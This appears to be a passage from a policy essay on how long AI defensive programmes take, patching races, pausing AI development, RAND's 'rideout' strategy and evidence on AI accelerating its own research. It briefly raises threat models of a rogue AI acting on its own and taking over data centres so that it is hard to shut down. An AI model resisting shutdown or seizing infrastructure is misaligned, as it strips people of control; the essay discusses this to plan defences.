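To finish within four months of the dangerous ability first appearing, a 24-month programme would have to start 20 months before any AI system had that ability. Toner suggests gaining time by delaying the ability's spread and by forecasting the ability earlier. If developers kept it from spreading for an extra year, the programme could start eight months before the ability first appeared.

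Governments that act before the danger exists may waste money by committing to measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may be unprepared. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

The buffer may not help at all against a rogue AI. Toner's argument concerns people who misuse AI, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI that acts on its own. People with bad intentions usually have to wait for access to a new model, but a rogue AI may itself be the new model. Hugging Face, for instance, had no chance to study the unreleased model that most of its attackers ran on.

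### What would help defenders keep up?

Early access lets defenders use the strongest models before attackers have anything comparable. AISI reports that defenders have already made significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. But engineers still have to repair those flaws. If an AI finds 1,000 flaws a week and engineers can repair 200, the list of known but unrepaired flaws grows by 800 a week, and anyone who stole the list would know where to attack.

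Automated patching would help with the repairs, but publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so everyone else has to install the fix before attackers can exploit it. Suppose attackers need 60 days to turn a published fix into an attack. A company that installs fixes within 30 days is then safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the same company could be exposed for up to 28 days unless it speeds up too.

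Installing every fix immediately also has risks. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. AI that writes fixes could also test them, which would reduce this risk. But a power station can't restart its control system whenever a new fix arrives, and many old machines will never receive one.

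### Slowing AI down

Slower AI progress would help every kind of defence. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, the time horizon would grow 8-fold during a 24-month programme instead of 64-fold. A six-month pause would reduce the growth to about 23-fold, if the hardening work continued. A two-week pause, like the one OpenAI announced in August 2026, would reduce it only to about 59-fold.

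In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, did not (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The disagreement matters for defence because one company pausing alone would give defenders little extra time. They would still have to prepare for its rivals' models.

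The Knight First Amendment Institute objects more generally that extraordinary government restrictions impose extraordinary burdens. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of inspections and diplomacy, and sometimes military force, and it has worked as well as it has because bombs need enriched uranium. This is a strong argument against trying to ban a particular AI ability permanently. It is weaker against slowing the most advanced systems for a few years, because training them requires enormous numbers of advanced chips, which are a physical bottleneck like enriched uranium.

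The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes gaining time by extending the United States' lead in AI. It recommends stricter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and helping companies stop foreign rivals from copying their models' abilities. A country with a one-year lead could slow down for several months without falling behind. But defenders gain time only if the country does slow down, and a government that valued its lead highly might be reluctant to.

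### Surviving without winning the race

Countries might be less inclined to race if they didn't think coming second would be fatal. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand the transition to artificial general intelligence however it unfolds. Under this strategy, the country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

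The idea comes from the Cold War. A country whose nuclear forces could survive a first strike could wait to find out whether a warning was real before launching them. Similarly, a government that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to skip safety tests or attack the rival's data centres first. That expectation would also ease the commitment problem that rapid shifts in power create.

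Frelinger and Mueller focus mainly on conflict between states, and measures that protect against a rival state don't always protect against a rogue AI. Backup electricity and dispersed data centres would help the AI industry survive an enemy attack, but they would also make it harder to cut off an AI that had taken over those data centres, unless their owners kept a reliable way to shut them down.

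### Is AI speeding up its own development?

All these plans would have less time to work if AI began to improve itself faster and faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR's best guess is that about 80 per cent of the acceleration comes from using AI in research, and it found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next year.

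This is serious evidence, but outsiders can't check most of it, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledges that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more remarkable than it is.

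Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time its AI makes it possible to achieve two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In August the company said that its models had not reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, so almost four months passed before the public learned that the models might have crossed it.

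thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, less than a year away. Other evidence from METR suggests it will take longer. In a test described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had been improving for almost two years. People had needed about $2,500 worth of work for each one per cent gain. With up to $10,000 to spend on each run, the best AI model achieved a gain of about 1.5 per cent and some achieved nothing. The models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones may do better.

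AI systems also remain weak at deciding what is worth doing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November update, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

Both sets of findings can be true. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists human researchers and does little on its own. If people still had to do 40 per cent of research at their usual speed, research would be at most 2.5 times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. Acceleration could sustain itself only if AI took over the remaining work, which includes much of the judgement it still lacks.

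Progress could also slow down. Bengio and colleagues think AI could plausibly plateau by 2030, perhaps because developers run short of data or energy, but they find continued progress and dramatic acceleration plausible too. Part of the recent growth may come from developers devoting a larger share of their computing to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and that share can't keep rising indefinitely.

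### Gradual or sudden progress

If progress is gradual, defenders can learn from each generation of AI before the next one arrives. The incidents of 2026 led companies to change their monitoring and security, and companies will probably have more chances to learn this way. Long programmes are worthwhile in this case even if they finish late, because much of the equipment they protect will still be in use. Defenders would need a permanent budget, since each new generation of AI could break some of the defences built against the last.

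If AI improves suddenly, a country will be able to use only the defences it already has, as participants in RAND's crisis exercise recognised. That is a reason to prefer simple measures that a country can finish quickly, especially those that don't depend on matching the attacker's skill, such as manual controls and stored food.

Suppose a government can fund only one of two defence programmes. The quick one takes six months and would stop 30 per cent of serious attacks. The thorough one takes 24 months and would stop 60 per cent, but gives no protection until it is complete. If a sudden jump in AI led to an attack after a year, only the quick programme would be ready. If the attack came after two years, the thorough programme would be twice as likely to stop it. The government should therefore choose the quick programme if it thinks the early attack is more likely than the later one. It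 could reduce this trade-off by dividing the thorough programme into stages that each provide some protection, and starting with the quickest.

A jump to superintelligence might defeat both programmes, which is a reason to also slow or prohibit the most advanced AI.
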